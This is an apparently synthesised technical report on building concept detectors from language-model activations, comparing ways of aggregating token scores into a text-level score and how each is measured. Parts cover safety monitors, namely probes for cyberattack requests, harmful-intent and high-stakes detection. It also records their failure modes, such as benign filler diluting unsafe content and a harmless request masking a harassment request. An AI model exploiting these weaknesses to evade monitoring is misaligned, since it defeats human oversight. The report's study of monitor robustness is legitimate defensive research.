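# Detecting whether a text contains a concept from a language model's token-level activations

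## What it means for a text to contain a concept, and the parts of a detector

Concept detection means deciding whether a text contains a given concept, such as anger, a legal claim or a request for dangerous information, from the numbers that a language model computes as it processes the text. The text, which may be a sentence, a passage or a whole conversation, is called the *sample*. The model computes these numbers separately for each piece of the sample, so much of the difficulty lies in combining several hundred measurements into one yes-or-no answer about the whole sample.

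### From a text to token scores

A language model breaks its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called the token's *activation* at that layer. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) studies emotion concepts in Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers and produces 4,608 numbers per token at each layer. Models of this kind read from left to right, so a token's activation can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. A single activation therefore holds some of the preceding context, although in compressed and filtered form, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out.

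Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of activations. A *concept vector* v is such a direction, and the *token score* of token i is the dot product of its activation zᵢ with v:

sᵢ = zᵢ · v

The score is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two lists. A large positive score means that the activation points along the concept's direction, a score near zero means that it has little component in that direction, and a negative score means that it points away. Hollowell assumes that one direction is enough for one concept, but warns that a single vector may capture blended or complex emotions poorly.

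The simplest recipe for v is the *difference in means*. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model's output, collect activations H⁺ from texts that express the concept and H⁻ from texts that do not, and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean(H⁺) − mean(H⁻)

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations while the model stays fixed. A linear probe also yields a direction, v, which training adjusts until the sigmoid of z · v, a number between 0 and 1, matches the yes-or-no labels as closely as possible. AXBENCH gives every token the label of the text it comes from, so a comma in an angry message counts as an example of anger. Difference in means tolerates much of this mislabeling because commas appear in both averages and largely cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

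A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) provides candidate directions without concept labels. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, so any one feature is zero on most tokens. If a feature's activity tracks the concept, that activity can serve as the token score.

### Four choices

A list of token scores does not yet answer the question about the sample. A complete detector consists of four choices:

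1. a token score sᵢ, which in practice means a concept vector and a way of fitting it;
2. an *aggregation rule* G, which turns all the token scores into one sample score;
3. the layer from which the activations come;
4. a *threshold* t.

The concept counts as present when G(s₁, …, sₙ) ≥ t. This report often refers to two aggregation rules. *Max aggregation* takes the highest token score as the sample score, and *mean aggregation* takes the average. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) build their detectors from these four parts in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*. They pick the layer and threshold that work best on validation data (samples set aside for tuning) for each combination of concept and aggregation rule, because different concepts become readable at different depths of the model.

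The choices for a detector's parts depend on each other. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted a concept vector to activations at the last token of each text. Scoring new texts at their last token worked better in every comparison than scoring all tokens with the same vector and taking the maximum. Activations in the middle of a text have a different mean and spread, so a vector fitted at the end may not suit them, and the paper did not test a vector fitted on all positions. It rightly treats the result as evidence against changing one part of a detector while leaving the rest alone, not against max aggregation itself.

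Papers can also be unclear about the aggregation rule. Wu and colleagues describe the sample score as the maximum over tokens when they define the detection task, but as the mean over tokens when they report the results. A reader cannot tell from these two passages which rule produced the published figures.

### Presence somewhere and presence in the whole

To choose G, we must first decide what "contains" means. In *presence somewhere*, a text contains a concept if the concept occurs anywhere in it, so one threat in a long message is enough. In *whole-text presence*, the concept is a property of the text as a whole, such as a formal tone, and no single part of the text is enough to determine whether it is present.

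Machine-learning researchers have worked with the same distinction for decades under the name of multiple-instance learning. There the data come in bags of instances, and only the bag has a label. A drug molecule, for example, can take many shapes, and it binds to its target if at least one of those shapes binds, but an experimenter observes only whether the molecule works. In their survey Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), in *Multiple Instance Learning*, state the *standard assumption* as follows: a positive bag contains at least one positive instance, and a negative bag contains none. If a text is the bag and its tokens are the instances, with hidden labels yᵢ of 0 or 1, the label of the text is

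Y = max(y₁, …, yₙ)

which is presence somewhere in exact form. Max aggregation puts token scores in the place of the hidden labels.

For everything else, Carbonneau and colleagues use the term *collective assumption*, meaning that more than one instance determines the label. In one of their examples, a photograph shows a traffic jam only if it shows many cars, so evidence of a single kind accumulates. In the other, a photograph shows a beach only if it shows both sand and water, since sand alone may be a desert and water alone the open sea. More sand can't make up for missing water. A legal claim may be like the beach, needing both a demand and a ground for the demand.

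Some papers define the collective assumption more narrowly. *Multiple Instance Learning for ECG Risk Stratification* (2018) assumes that positive and negative bags differ in their percentage of positive instances. *Mapping the Internet* (2021) equates a bag's label with the expected label of its instances, which an average estimates. It also shows that weighting the instances can produce either the collective or the standard assumption. Equal weights give the collective assumption, and the standard one results when every negative instance has zero weight and at least one positive instance has positive weight. *Kernel Self-Attention in Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) describes an intermediate assumption, that a concept must occur at least a set number of times. For example, a forum moderator might overlook one swear word but not five.

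*A bag-to-class divergence approach to multiple-instance learning* (2018) lists text categorisation among the applications that violate the standard assumption. But in a language model, each token's activation also reflects the tokens before it. The activation at the full stop ending a courteous paragraph could in principle encode that the whole paragraph was courteous, so a single high score there would reveal a property of the whole text. The notion of presence therefore determines which answer is correct for a given sample, but where in the activations the evidence for that answer appears is an empirical question.

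### Five hard cases

The sentence "I am not angry" contains anger as a topic, but on its face it does not contain the speaker's own anger, on either notion of presence. The concept vector will follow whichever meaning its training examples had. The model processes "not" before "angry", so the score at "angry" can reflect the negation. In "Angry? Me? Never", the score at "Angry" cannot reflect the later denial, and max aggregation keeps that early score whatever follows. Hollowell found that most of the top-scoring passages for the concept vectors *desperate* and *surprised* had no relevant emotional content. The high scores fell on citation and figure tokens and on contractions such as "don't" and "couldn't", so a negation can raise the score of an emotion that nobody in the text feels.

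Goldberg and colleagues started from sarcastic tweets whose writers had also supplied a sincere version, and had the language model GPT-4o surround each tweet with literal, neutral sentences. In one sample, the writer looks at a week full of assignments and then remarks that college has given them nothing but a caffeine addiction. The labels mark every token in the sarcastic remark as an *in-concept token*, meaning one that lies inside a stretch labelled as expressing the concept. At the scale of sentences, then, the concept is present somewhere in the text. But no word in the remark is sarcastic on its own, and the situation that prompts the remark is part of the evidence for sarcasm. In some of the samples that situation is described only after the remark, so part of the evidence lies outside the labelled stretch.

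A text can repeat a statement without endorsing it. A newspaper report that quotes a threat contains a threat, but the report as a whole is not threatening. Max aggregation will tend to flag it unless the concept vector distinguishes quoting a threat from making one. Another option is to define the concept as the unendorsed statement. In PERSUADE, a corpus of argumentative essays by American school students that Goldberg and colleagues use, annotators mark counterclaims, the views a writer presents in order to argue against them. One student who wants the president elected by popular vote concedes why people like the Electoral College. A search for counterclaims should find that passage, but a detector of support for the Electoral College should not count it as the essay's position.

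Suppose a letter is polite on the whole but contains one insult. Whether it counts as rude depends on which of the two notions we use. Someone screening mail for abuse needs to know that it contains an insult, while someone studying the conventions of business correspondence needs to know that it is polite overall.

A text can be polite without any single word making it so. "Would you have a moment to look at this before Friday, if it isn't too much trouble?" stays polite if you remove any one of its softening phrases. An annotator asked to mark the polite tokens would have to mark nearly all of them or none. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), a benchmark of ways to compress a passage into one vector, includes deference among its 17 concepts, along with academic tone and bureaucratic register, whose signal is also spread broadly over the passage.

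An example with invented numbers shows why the last two cases need different detectors. Suppose that a letter has 200 tokens, and that token scores in ordinary text vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score in an ordinary letter is then about 2.7, so max aggregation easily detects an insult that gives one token a score of 6. The insult raises the mean by only 0.03, while the means of ordinary letters already vary by about 0.07. If politeness instead adds 0.3 to every token's score, the mean rises by 0.3, more than four times its usual variation. The maximum also rises by 0.3, but this is hard to detect because maxima vary by about 0.4 from letter to letter. In real text, neighbouring tokens share context, so their scores are not independent and averaging removes less noise than in this example.

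The same preference appears in test data. Goldberg and colleagues define detection as determining whether a concept appears anywhere in a sample, and they built their emotion and sarcasm samples by placing an expressive passage in neutral text. Agarwal's passages for academic tone are 300 to 500 tokens long and have the tone throughout. The result of comparing aggregation rules on either dataset therefore depends partly on which notion of presence its labels use. However, Carbonneau and colleagues cite a review which found that algorithms built on the collective assumption also do well on data that fit the standard assumption, including a well-known set of drug molecules.

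### Whether and where

*Detection* is deciding whether a sample contains a concept, and *localisation* is finding where in the sample the concept occurs. Success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other, so a successful detector's highest-scoring token may not be where the concept occurs.

Carbonneau and colleagues explain why a good detector can be poor at locating a concept, and why a token classifier with excellent accuracy can be useless for detection. Under the standard assumption, one correctly identified token is enough to label a positive text correctly, whatever mistakes the classifier makes on the other tokens. In a negative text, a single false alarm makes the label wrong. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the tokens in every negative text, it is right about 99% of those tokens but mislabels every one of the texts. Summarizing earlier comparisons, the survey reports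 that the best method for labelling bags (here, texts) is rarely the best for labelling instances (tokens).

A detector can recognize that a text contains a concept while leaving most of the tokens labelled with that concept unmarked. DebugML, the project page for Goldberg and colleagues' work, reports that in most samples fewer than one in five in-concept tokens belong to the high-scoring group their detector relies on. Hollowell's work on emotion vectors suggests that the highest-scoring token may also be irrelevant to the concept. He ran 171 vectors over 47,274 documents and examined the highest-scoring token for each. In 52.6% of cases it was a numeral, a punctuation mark, whitespace or a function word. Among the top-scoring documents, 148 contained the name of the emotion, but that word was the highest-scoring token in only 9 of them (6.1%).

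The vectors still have some value despite these figures. The emotion vectors peaked on such empty tokens 51.5% of the time, compared with 66.0% for random directions, and the passages around their peaks mostly fit the emotion. Many of the numerals belonged to placeholders like "NAME_1", which had replaced a person's name where the text described that person's feelings. Earlier work that Hollowell cites suggests that models may also collect information about sentiment at punctuation and names. Under either explanation, the vector is active in the right part of the text, but the token where it peaks is misleading.

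### Measuring a detector

Suppose that a detector judges 1,000 samples, of which 100 contain the concept.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Sample score at or above t | 80 | 40 |
| Sample score below t | 20 | 860 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged samples that do contain the concept: 80 of 120, or 0.67. *Recall* is the share of concept-containing samples that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 0.80. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two,

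F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which here comes to 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two ingredients, so a detector cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the one sample it is surest of. The *false positive rate* is the share of concept-free samples that the detector flags by mistake: 40 of 900, or 0.044.

Unlike recall and the false positive rate, precision and F1 depend on how common the concept is. If the same detector with the same threshold is run on 1,000 samples of which only 10 contain the concept, it will flag 8 of those and about 44 of the others. Precision falls to 0.15 and F1 to 0.26. A detector that flags every sample gets an F1 of 0.67 when half the samples contain the concept, and 0.02 when one in a hundred does. An F1 score therefore means little unless the share of positives is also reported. Wu and colleagues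 report F1 twice, once with half the samples positive and once after adding 3,600 negatives, which brings the positives down to about 1%. The ranking of the methods changed little between the two settings, though two of the weaker ones scored much lower in the second.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold t moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it equals the probability that a random sample with the concept scores higher than a random sample without it, which is how Agarwal defines the measure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC therefore depends on the token score, the aggregation rule and the layer, while F1 also depends on the threshold. AUROC does not account for how rare the concept is, so when the concept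 is rare, most of the detections from a detector with a high AUROC can still be false alarms.

A high AUROC also doesn't show that the activations contributed anything beyond the vocabulary of the text. Averaged over four model-and-layer settings in AXBENCH, difference in means reached 0.942. A bag-of-words classifier, which counts words without using the model's activations, reached 0.914, even though Wu and colleagues had added hard negatives to the test set. These are texts that use a word related to the concept in a different sense.

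## Turning many token scores into one score for the text

An aggregation rule G takes the token scores s₁, …, sₙ of a sample and returns one number. Many rules are possible. Agarwal compares 19 ways to reduce a passage to one vector, which is a related problem. Eight rules recur in work on probes, and most of them fall between two extremes, using only the highest token score and weighting every token equally.

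### One token or every token

Max aggregation keeps the highest score:

G = max(s₁, …, sₙ)

Using the highest token score as the text's score works if nearly every text with the concept has at least one token that outscores all the tokens of nearly every text without it. The other tokens in a text with the concept can have any lower score. But a single stray high score in a text without the concept causes a false alarm.

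Mean aggregation gives every token the same weight:

G = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n

Adding up token scores lets a weak signal repeated often count as much as one strong signal. Ten tokens at 0.3 produce the same sample score as one token at 3 and nine at 0. Negative scores in one passage can also cancel the positive scores of another passage that expresses the concept.

The *last-token rule* ignores every score but the final one:

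G = sₙ

Only the last activation can depend on the whole text, so *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) interprets it as containing a summary. But training a model to predict the next token doesn't guarantee that it carries a given concept forward to the last position. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), which studies probes that estimate a model's uncertainty, gives some reason to doubt that the last activation is a summary. Probes that used the average activation over the model's response did about as well on familiar data as probes that used the response's last token, and did better on unfamiliar data. Using a randomly chosen response token was about as robust as using the last one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the last token holds a special summary.

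### Four short texts

Suppose that text A contains a concept and text B does not, and that their ten tokens have these scores:

- A: 0.1, 0, 0.2, 3.0, 0.4, 0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.2, 0.1
- B: 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3

The scores of A sum to 4.0 and those of B to 5.0, so the means are 0.40 and 0.50. Mean aggregation therefore ranks B above A, even though only A expresses the concept, and any threshold that accepts A also accepts B. The maxima are 3.0 and 0.7, so max aggregation ranks the texts correctly by a wide margin. Text B might share a subject with texts that express the concept, which would raise all its scores a little without making any of them high.

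Now take politeness as the concept. Text C is polite throughout, and text D is neutral except for one token that happens to score high:

- C: 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9
- D: 0, 0, 0, 1.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

The means are 0.91 and 0.15, so mean aggregation ranks the two texts correctly. The maxima are 1.0 and 1.5, so max aggregation now ranks the neutral text higher. Neither rule is better in general, and the two pairs differ only in where the evidence and the noise are.

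### Rules between the maximum and the average

The *mean of the top k* averages the k highest scores. Writing s₍₁₎ ≥ s₍₂₎ ≥ … for the scores in descending order,

G = (s₍₁₎ + … + s₍ₖ₎) / k

The average of the k highest token scores is the maximum when k = 1 and the mean when k = n, the number of tokens in the text. This rule assumes that a text with the concept has about k informative tokens, which can be anywhere in the text.

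A *softmax* rule uses all the scores but gives higher ones more weight:

G = Σᵢ aᵢsᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(sᵢ/φ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/φ)

The weights aᵢ are positive and sum to 1. The temperature φ sets how much more weight higher-scoring tokens get. As φ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the highest-scoring token and the rule becomes the maximum. As φ grows, the weights even out and the rule becomes the mean. Whether a temperature is high depends on the scale of the scores. For text A, φ = 1 gives 2.04 and φ = 20 gives 0.44, which is again below text B's score of 0.50.

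The *maximum of rolling means* averages the scores in every window of T consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average:

G = maxᵢ (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁ + … + sᵢ₊T₋₁) / T

This rule assumes that the evidence forms a continuous stretch of roughly T tokens. A single high-scoring token contributes only 1/T of its score. The formula is undefined for texts shorter than T tokens, so an implementation needs a separate convention for them, such as averaging the scores of all their tokens.

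An *exponential moving average* (EMA) smooths the scores with a memory that fades instead of a fixed window:

e₀ = 0, eᵢ = αsᵢ + (1 − α)eᵢ₋₁, G = max(e₁, …, eₙ)

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule with α = 0.5. The current token has a weight of 0.5, the one before it 0.25, and the one before that 0.125, so the latest four tokens have about 94% of the total weight. A lone spike keeps half its height, which makes this setting much closer to the maximum than a rolling mean over ten tokens. Using this setting assumes that evidence comes in short runs. A monitor can update the score as each token arrives because it needs to store only the previous value eᵢ₋₁ and the highest value so far.

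The table shows how these rules score the four texts, with k = 3, φ = 1, T = 3 and α = 0.5.

| Rule | A (concept) | B (no concept) | C (polite) | D (neutral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Last token | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Mean of top 3 | 1.20 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Softmax | 2.04 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 1.20 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
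| Maximum of EMA | 1.56 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

All four intermediate rules rank both pairs correctly, but small changes to the texts can make them fail. If the two tokens after the stray one in D also score 1.5, all four rules rank D above C. The mean still ranks the two texts correctly, because D's mean rises only to 0.45. A single setting (k, φ, T or α) determines both how much noise an intermediate rule tolerates and how much evidence it requires.

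*Learned attention* does not fix the weights in advance. It uses two trained vectors, a query q that determines how much each token counts and a concept vector v that determines what the token counts for:

G = Σᵢ aᵢ(zᵢ · v), where aᵢ = exp(zᵢ · q) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ · q)

If q is zero, all weights are equal and the rule is the mean. If q equals v/φ, it is the softmax rule. For any other q, a token can get a large weight without scoring high for the concept. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) shows a prompt in which the word "jammer" has a high concept score, but the low-scoring words "research" and "purposes" receive most of the attention, and the probe classifies the prompt as low-stakes. A softmax rule could not weight the tokens this way, since it always gives the highest-scoring token the largest weight. Using a separate q requires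 learning a second vector from the same labels.

Kramár and colleagues also test a rule they call MultiMax, which has several concept vectors v₁, …, v_H and adds up their separate maxima:

G = Σₕ maxᵢ (yᵢ · vₕ)

Here yᵢ is the activation after a small neural network transforms it. The rule could suit a concept with several necessary parts, such as a legal claim that needs both a demand and a ground. One vector can give a high score to the demand in the opening sentence, and another can give a high score to the ground at the end. Repeating the demand adds nothing, because the rule uses only each vector's highest token score. However, an unusually high score for the demand can make up for a missing ground, because the rule adds the maxima without requiring each to be high.

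### Scoring first or pooling first

All these rules score the tokens and then combine the scores. One could also combine the activations into a single vector, the pooled embedding, and score that vector once. For the mean, the order makes no difference. With a linear score sᵢ = zᵢ · v,

(1/n) Σᵢ (zᵢ · v) = ((1/n) Σᵢ zᵢ) · v

because the dot product distributes over sums and constant factors can be moved outside it. The left side is the average of the token scores, and the right side is the score of the averaged activation. Adding a constant b to every score changes both sides by b. Mean aggregation and mean pooling with the same v are therefore the same detector, and an experiment that found a difference between them would have found a bug.

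Each form still has a practical advantage. Averaging the activations first means storing one vector per text instead of one per token. Scoring the tokens first, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does, provides a heatmap of the text without extra computation.

Averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the averaged activations only if both use the same vector and the score is linear. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fits a new direction to the averaged activations when it tests mean pooling, so its comparison with the last-token rule changes both the vector and the rule. Passing each score through a sigmoid before averaging also breaks the equality. Two tokens with scores 6 and −2 have sigmoid values of 0.998 and 0.119, which average to 0.56, but the sigmoid of their mean score, 2, is 0.88. The equality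 also fails for any detector that applies a nonlinear network to each token before averaging.

Even with a linear score, taking the maximum before scoring can give a different result from taking it after. Let a text have two tokens with activations z₁ = (2, 0) and z₂ = (0, 2), and let the concept vector be w = (1, −1). The token scores are 2 and −2, so max aggregation gives 2. Coordinate-wise max pooling instead takes the largest value in each dimension, which produces (2, 2), a vector that matches neither token's activation. Its score is 2 − 2 = 0 because the first token's evidence for the concept cancels with the second token's evidence against it.

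This mixing can also help. With w = (1, 1), both tokens score 2, but the pooled vector scores 4. If both tokens were (2, 0), the maximum token score and the pooled score would both be 2. Coordinate-wise max pooling can therefore distinguish a text that has both parts of a concept from one that has the same part twice, whereas max aggregation with this w gives the two texts the same score.

Papers use "max pooling" for both operations, so readers have to check which one is meant. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses the term for the highest token score. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) and *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* use it for the coordinate-wise operation.

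*Covariance pooling* keeps information that averages and maxima both lose. Suppose one text has two tokens with activations (2, 2) and (0, 0), and another has two tokens with activations (2, 0) and (0, 2). Both texts have the mean (1, 1) and the coordinate-wise maximum (2, 2), but only in the first do the two properties occur at the same token. The average product of the two coordinates distinguishes the texts because it is 2 for the first and 0 for the second. Such averages of products are second-order statistics, which *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) treats as the simplest information that mean pooling loses.

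A full table of products would be enormous for activations with thousands of dimensions. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* therefore uses trained matrices L and R to reduce each activation to k numbers in two different ways, and averages the products of those:

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (Lᵀzᵢ)(Rᵀzᵢ)ᵀ

A linear classifier then takes the k × k entries of C as input. This rule measures how several properties vary together, so it needs more than one list of token scores, as do learned attention and MultiMax.

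### Training a token scorer from whole-text labels

Most datasets say whether a text contains a concept but not which tokens express it. Copying the text's label to every token, as AXBENCH does, is one way to train a token scorer anyway. The alternative leaves the tokens unlabelled and trains through the aggregation rule:

1. Compute the token scores sᵢ = zᵢ · v with the current vector v.
2. Aggregate them into G, and turn G into a probability p = σ(G + b), where σ is the sigmoid and b is a trained constant.
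3. Compare p with the text's label Y, which is 0 or 1, using the cross-entropy loss −Y log p − (1 − Y) log(1 − p).
4. Adjust v and b slightly to lower the loss, and repeat.

Kramár and colleagues train their probes with this kind of loss. The adjustment in step 4 follows the gradient of the loss, which by the chain rule is

∂loss/∂v = (p − Y) Σᵢ (∂G/∂sᵢ) zᵢ

The factor ∂G/∂sᵢ measures how much the sample score changes when token i's score changes, so the aggregation rule determines which tokens the probe learns from. Under the mean, the factor is 1/n for every token. Under the mean of the top k, it is 1/k for the k highest-scoring tokens and zero for the others. Under the maximum, it is nonzero only for the highest-scoring token, so a text of 500 tokens contributes a single activation to each update.

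This makes training with the maximum sensitive to the starting value of v. At first v is close to arbitrary, so the highest-scoring token of a positive text is probably irrelevant to the concept, and the update raises that token's score. If the same kind of token also occurs in negative texts, training lowers its score again, because even the highest-scoring token of a negative text must score low. If it occurs only in the positive texts, perhaps because they came from a different website with its own formatting, the negative texts don't lower its score, and the probe can keep relying on it.

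Methods from multiple-instance learning can give the scorer a better starting point. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one called sAwMIL, which treats a statement as a bag of token activations. The first of its two training stages fits a linear classifier to provisional token labels. At test time, the final classifier computes each token's margin, its signed distance from the decision boundary, and the highest margin becomes the statement's score. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared sAwMIL with a similar classifier trained only on the last token, testing how well each tracked whether a model treats a statement as true. sAwMIL did better in 46 of the 48 combinations of 16 models and three datasets. The two classifiers differ in how they are trained as well as in which tokens they use, so the result supports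 sAwMIL as a whole but does not show how much taking the maximum contributes.

Another remedy is to make training depend less on single tokens. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) start from a probe that averages scores over windows of 16 tokens and combines the windows with softmax-like weights. They argue that this acts much like a maximum and encourages the probe to rely on isolated technical keywords. They instead train on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows. They tested this on texts about chemical weapons, using a version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates. The score rose from 78.9% to 81.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 73.5% to 75.5% for Qwen3 8B and from 76.4% to 77.6% for Gemma 2 9B. All three models improved, but the gains were not large compared with the variation between runs, since the new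 method's results had a standard deviation of 0.9 to 2.8 points.

The eight windows are also not fully independent, because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. One spike therefore raises 16 windows at once and can fill all eight places by itself, though at a sixteenth of its height. He and colleagues add a penalty for uneven scores among the windows the probe treats as evidence. The penalty added another 0.5 to 0.7 points when they applied it only to harmless exchanges. Applying it to harmful exchanges as well removed that gain. They attribute the loss to harmful exchanges whose evidence lies in several separate places.

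### Changing the rule after training

A probe trained with one rule may work poorly with another, because training constrains the token scores only as far as the training rule uses them. Trying other rules on the same scores takes almost no extra compute, but it doesn't remove this problem. Suppose a harmless text has one token at 4 and nine at −1. Its mean is already low, at −0.5, so training with the mean does little to lower the 4. Under the maximum, the same text scores 4 and causes a false alarm. Similarly, training with the maximum requires only one high token score in each positive text. The remaining tokens can score anything below that, so their average may carry little information.

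In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, switching from the last token's score to the maximum token score lowered AUROC by up to 0.10, with the largest drop on truthfulness. Directions fitted to averaged activations and scored with the maximum never beat the last-token rule either.

Kramár and colleagues give a larger example, using probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows error rates on multi-turn conversations. The harmless conversations are easy to mistake for attacks because they discuss cybersecurity. The last column is a weighted error over all the test sets, with false alarms on ordinary traffic counting ten times as much as missed attacks.

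| Rule in training | Rule at test time | False alarms, harmless conversations | Missed attacks | Weighted error, all test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 8.2% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Mean | Maximum of EMA | 75.4% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention | Attention | 3.3% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention | MultiMax | 70.5% | 2.7% | 21.93% |
| MultiMax | MultiMax | 3.3% | 30.5% | 5.35% |

Switching to a maximum at test time caught nearly all the attacks but also flagged most of the harmless conversations. A probe trained with MultiMax has few false alarms under the same rule (last row), so the maximum alone does not cause them. Kramár and colleagues chose a new threshold for each combination, so the difference does not come from reusing an old threshold. However, they chose these thresholds on short prompts, and part of the effect may come from applying them to longer texts.

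Switching between similar rules after training can be harmless, but it can also raise the error. One probe takes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Its weighted error was 2.64% with that rule and 2.50% with MultiMax at test time, a difference well within the variation between training runs. In a version with 20 attention heads (20 separate pairs of query and concept vectors), the same switch raised the error from 2.74% to 4.50%. Anyone who changes the rule after training therefore has to validate the new combination as a new detector, ideally on texts like those it will be used on.

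### Six rules compared on high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues compared six of the rules, training and testing each probe with its own rule. The concept was a *high-stakes interaction*, where a language model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as a request for medical or investment advice. GPT-4o generated about 8,000 training texts in four languages, each about 20 to 200 words long. They then removed examples that a bag-of-words classifier could classify from telltale words such as "minor" or "trivial".

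McKenzie and colleagues tested the probes on six existing datasets that differ markedly from the training texts. These include conversations with chatbots, exchanges in which a model calls software tools, medical records and posts about mental health. GPT-4o labelled the samples, and the researchers discarded ambiguous ones. Half of each final set was high-stakes. All six probes read layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. The softmax probe used φ = 5, and the rolling means covered 40 tokens.

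Attention, softmax and the mean performed best and differed little. The last-token rule was consistently poor. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means were generally weaker than the top three, but nearly matched them on MTS Dialog, a set of doctor-patient conversations. The attention probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development data and 0.916 on the six test sets, where softmax scored slightly higher. Attention probes on two smaller models reached 0.913 (Gemma 3 27B) and 0.887 (Llama 3.1 8B).

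McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the three leading rules perform best because they use every token, and the stakes of a conversation often depend on its whole context. They think specific words may determine the stakes in MTS Dialog, which would favour the maximum. The ranking fits this explanation, but the exception on MTS Dialog is weak support for it because its test set has only 86 samples.

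Parts of the design may also have favoured averages. Removing examples with telltale words removes the evidence that a maximum uses best. All the rules shared one layer, chosen with an early probe design, whereas Goldberg and colleagues tune the layer separately for each rule. The amount of training data also matters, since the mean probe was the strongest on small training sets, while attention and softmax needed more examples to reach their best results. The comparison establishes that averaging suits this concept when labels describe whole conversations, and that learned weights improve only slightly on equal ones.

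*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found the opposite order for hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Coordinate-wise max pooling of learned token features beat mean pooling in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by 1.5 to 2.1 points of AUROC on average. Both versions used the same feature extractor and tuning budget, so the pooling rule was the main difference. One wrong name or date can make an otherwise accurate answer false, and averaging would dilute the evidence of that error.

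A single word could also change the classification of McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe, even though the probe averages over tokens. It classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after they deleted "emergency". The probe could also miss evidence that occupied only part of a prompt. Its score for a request for ways to harass people fell when they placed that request after one for a three-day Barcelona itinerary.

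## Why long texts are hard

In the Barcelona example, a single harmless request lowered the score of the harmful one beside it. A text of thousands of tokens can contain far more unrelated material. In long texts, mean aggregation tends to miss a concept that occurs in only a few places, while max aggregation tends to report a concept that is absent.

### Dilution under mean aggregation

Consider a text of n tokens whose scores vary independently with a standard deviation of s. Without the concept, the scores average zero. With it, k of the tokens score higher by m, which adds km to the sum of the scores and km/n to their mean. The mean also varies by chance from text to text, with a standard deviation of s/√n. The ratio of the two is the signal-to-noise ratio:

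(km/n) / (s/√n) = km / (s√n)

With k = 5 and m = 3s, the ratio is 1.5 at 100 tokens, 0.47 at 1,000 and 0.15 at 10,000. If the scores follow a normal distribution, these ratios correspond to AUROCs of 0.86, 0.63 and 0.54, so at 10,000 tokens the detector is barely better than guessing.

A fixed threshold makes the problem worse, because the shift in the mean shrinks as 1/n, not just as 1/√n. Suppose the threshold is 0.075s, halfway between the average scores of 100-token texts with and without the concept. At that length the detector misses 23% of the texts with the concept and flags 23% of the others. At 10,000 tokens the concept raises the mean by only 0.0015s, and the threshold is more than seven standard deviations above the average score of texts with the concept. The detector therefore misses practically all of those texts and flags practically none of the others.

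All this assumes that k stays the same as the text grows. If the concept takes up a constant share of the tokens, k grows with n and the ratio rises with √n. At a share of 5%, the ratio is 1.5 at 100 tokens and 15 at 10,000. So mean aggregation works better on long texts when the concept runs throughout. This may be why the mean did well in the comparison by McKenzie and colleagues, which used conversations of up to 4,000 tokens.

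Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured the effects of dilution and length separately in *LongGuard*. They tested safety classifiers (language models that label a text as safe or unsafe) rather than probes. They either surrounded a short unsafe text with harmless Wikipedia passages or repeated it to the same total length. As the total grew from 256 to 32,768 words, recall on unsafe texts fell from 76% to 25% with the Wikipedia filler, but only from 85% to 68% with repetition. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution. The smaller loss under repetition suggests that length alone also lowers recall, perhaps because the classifiers handle distant positions in a text less well.

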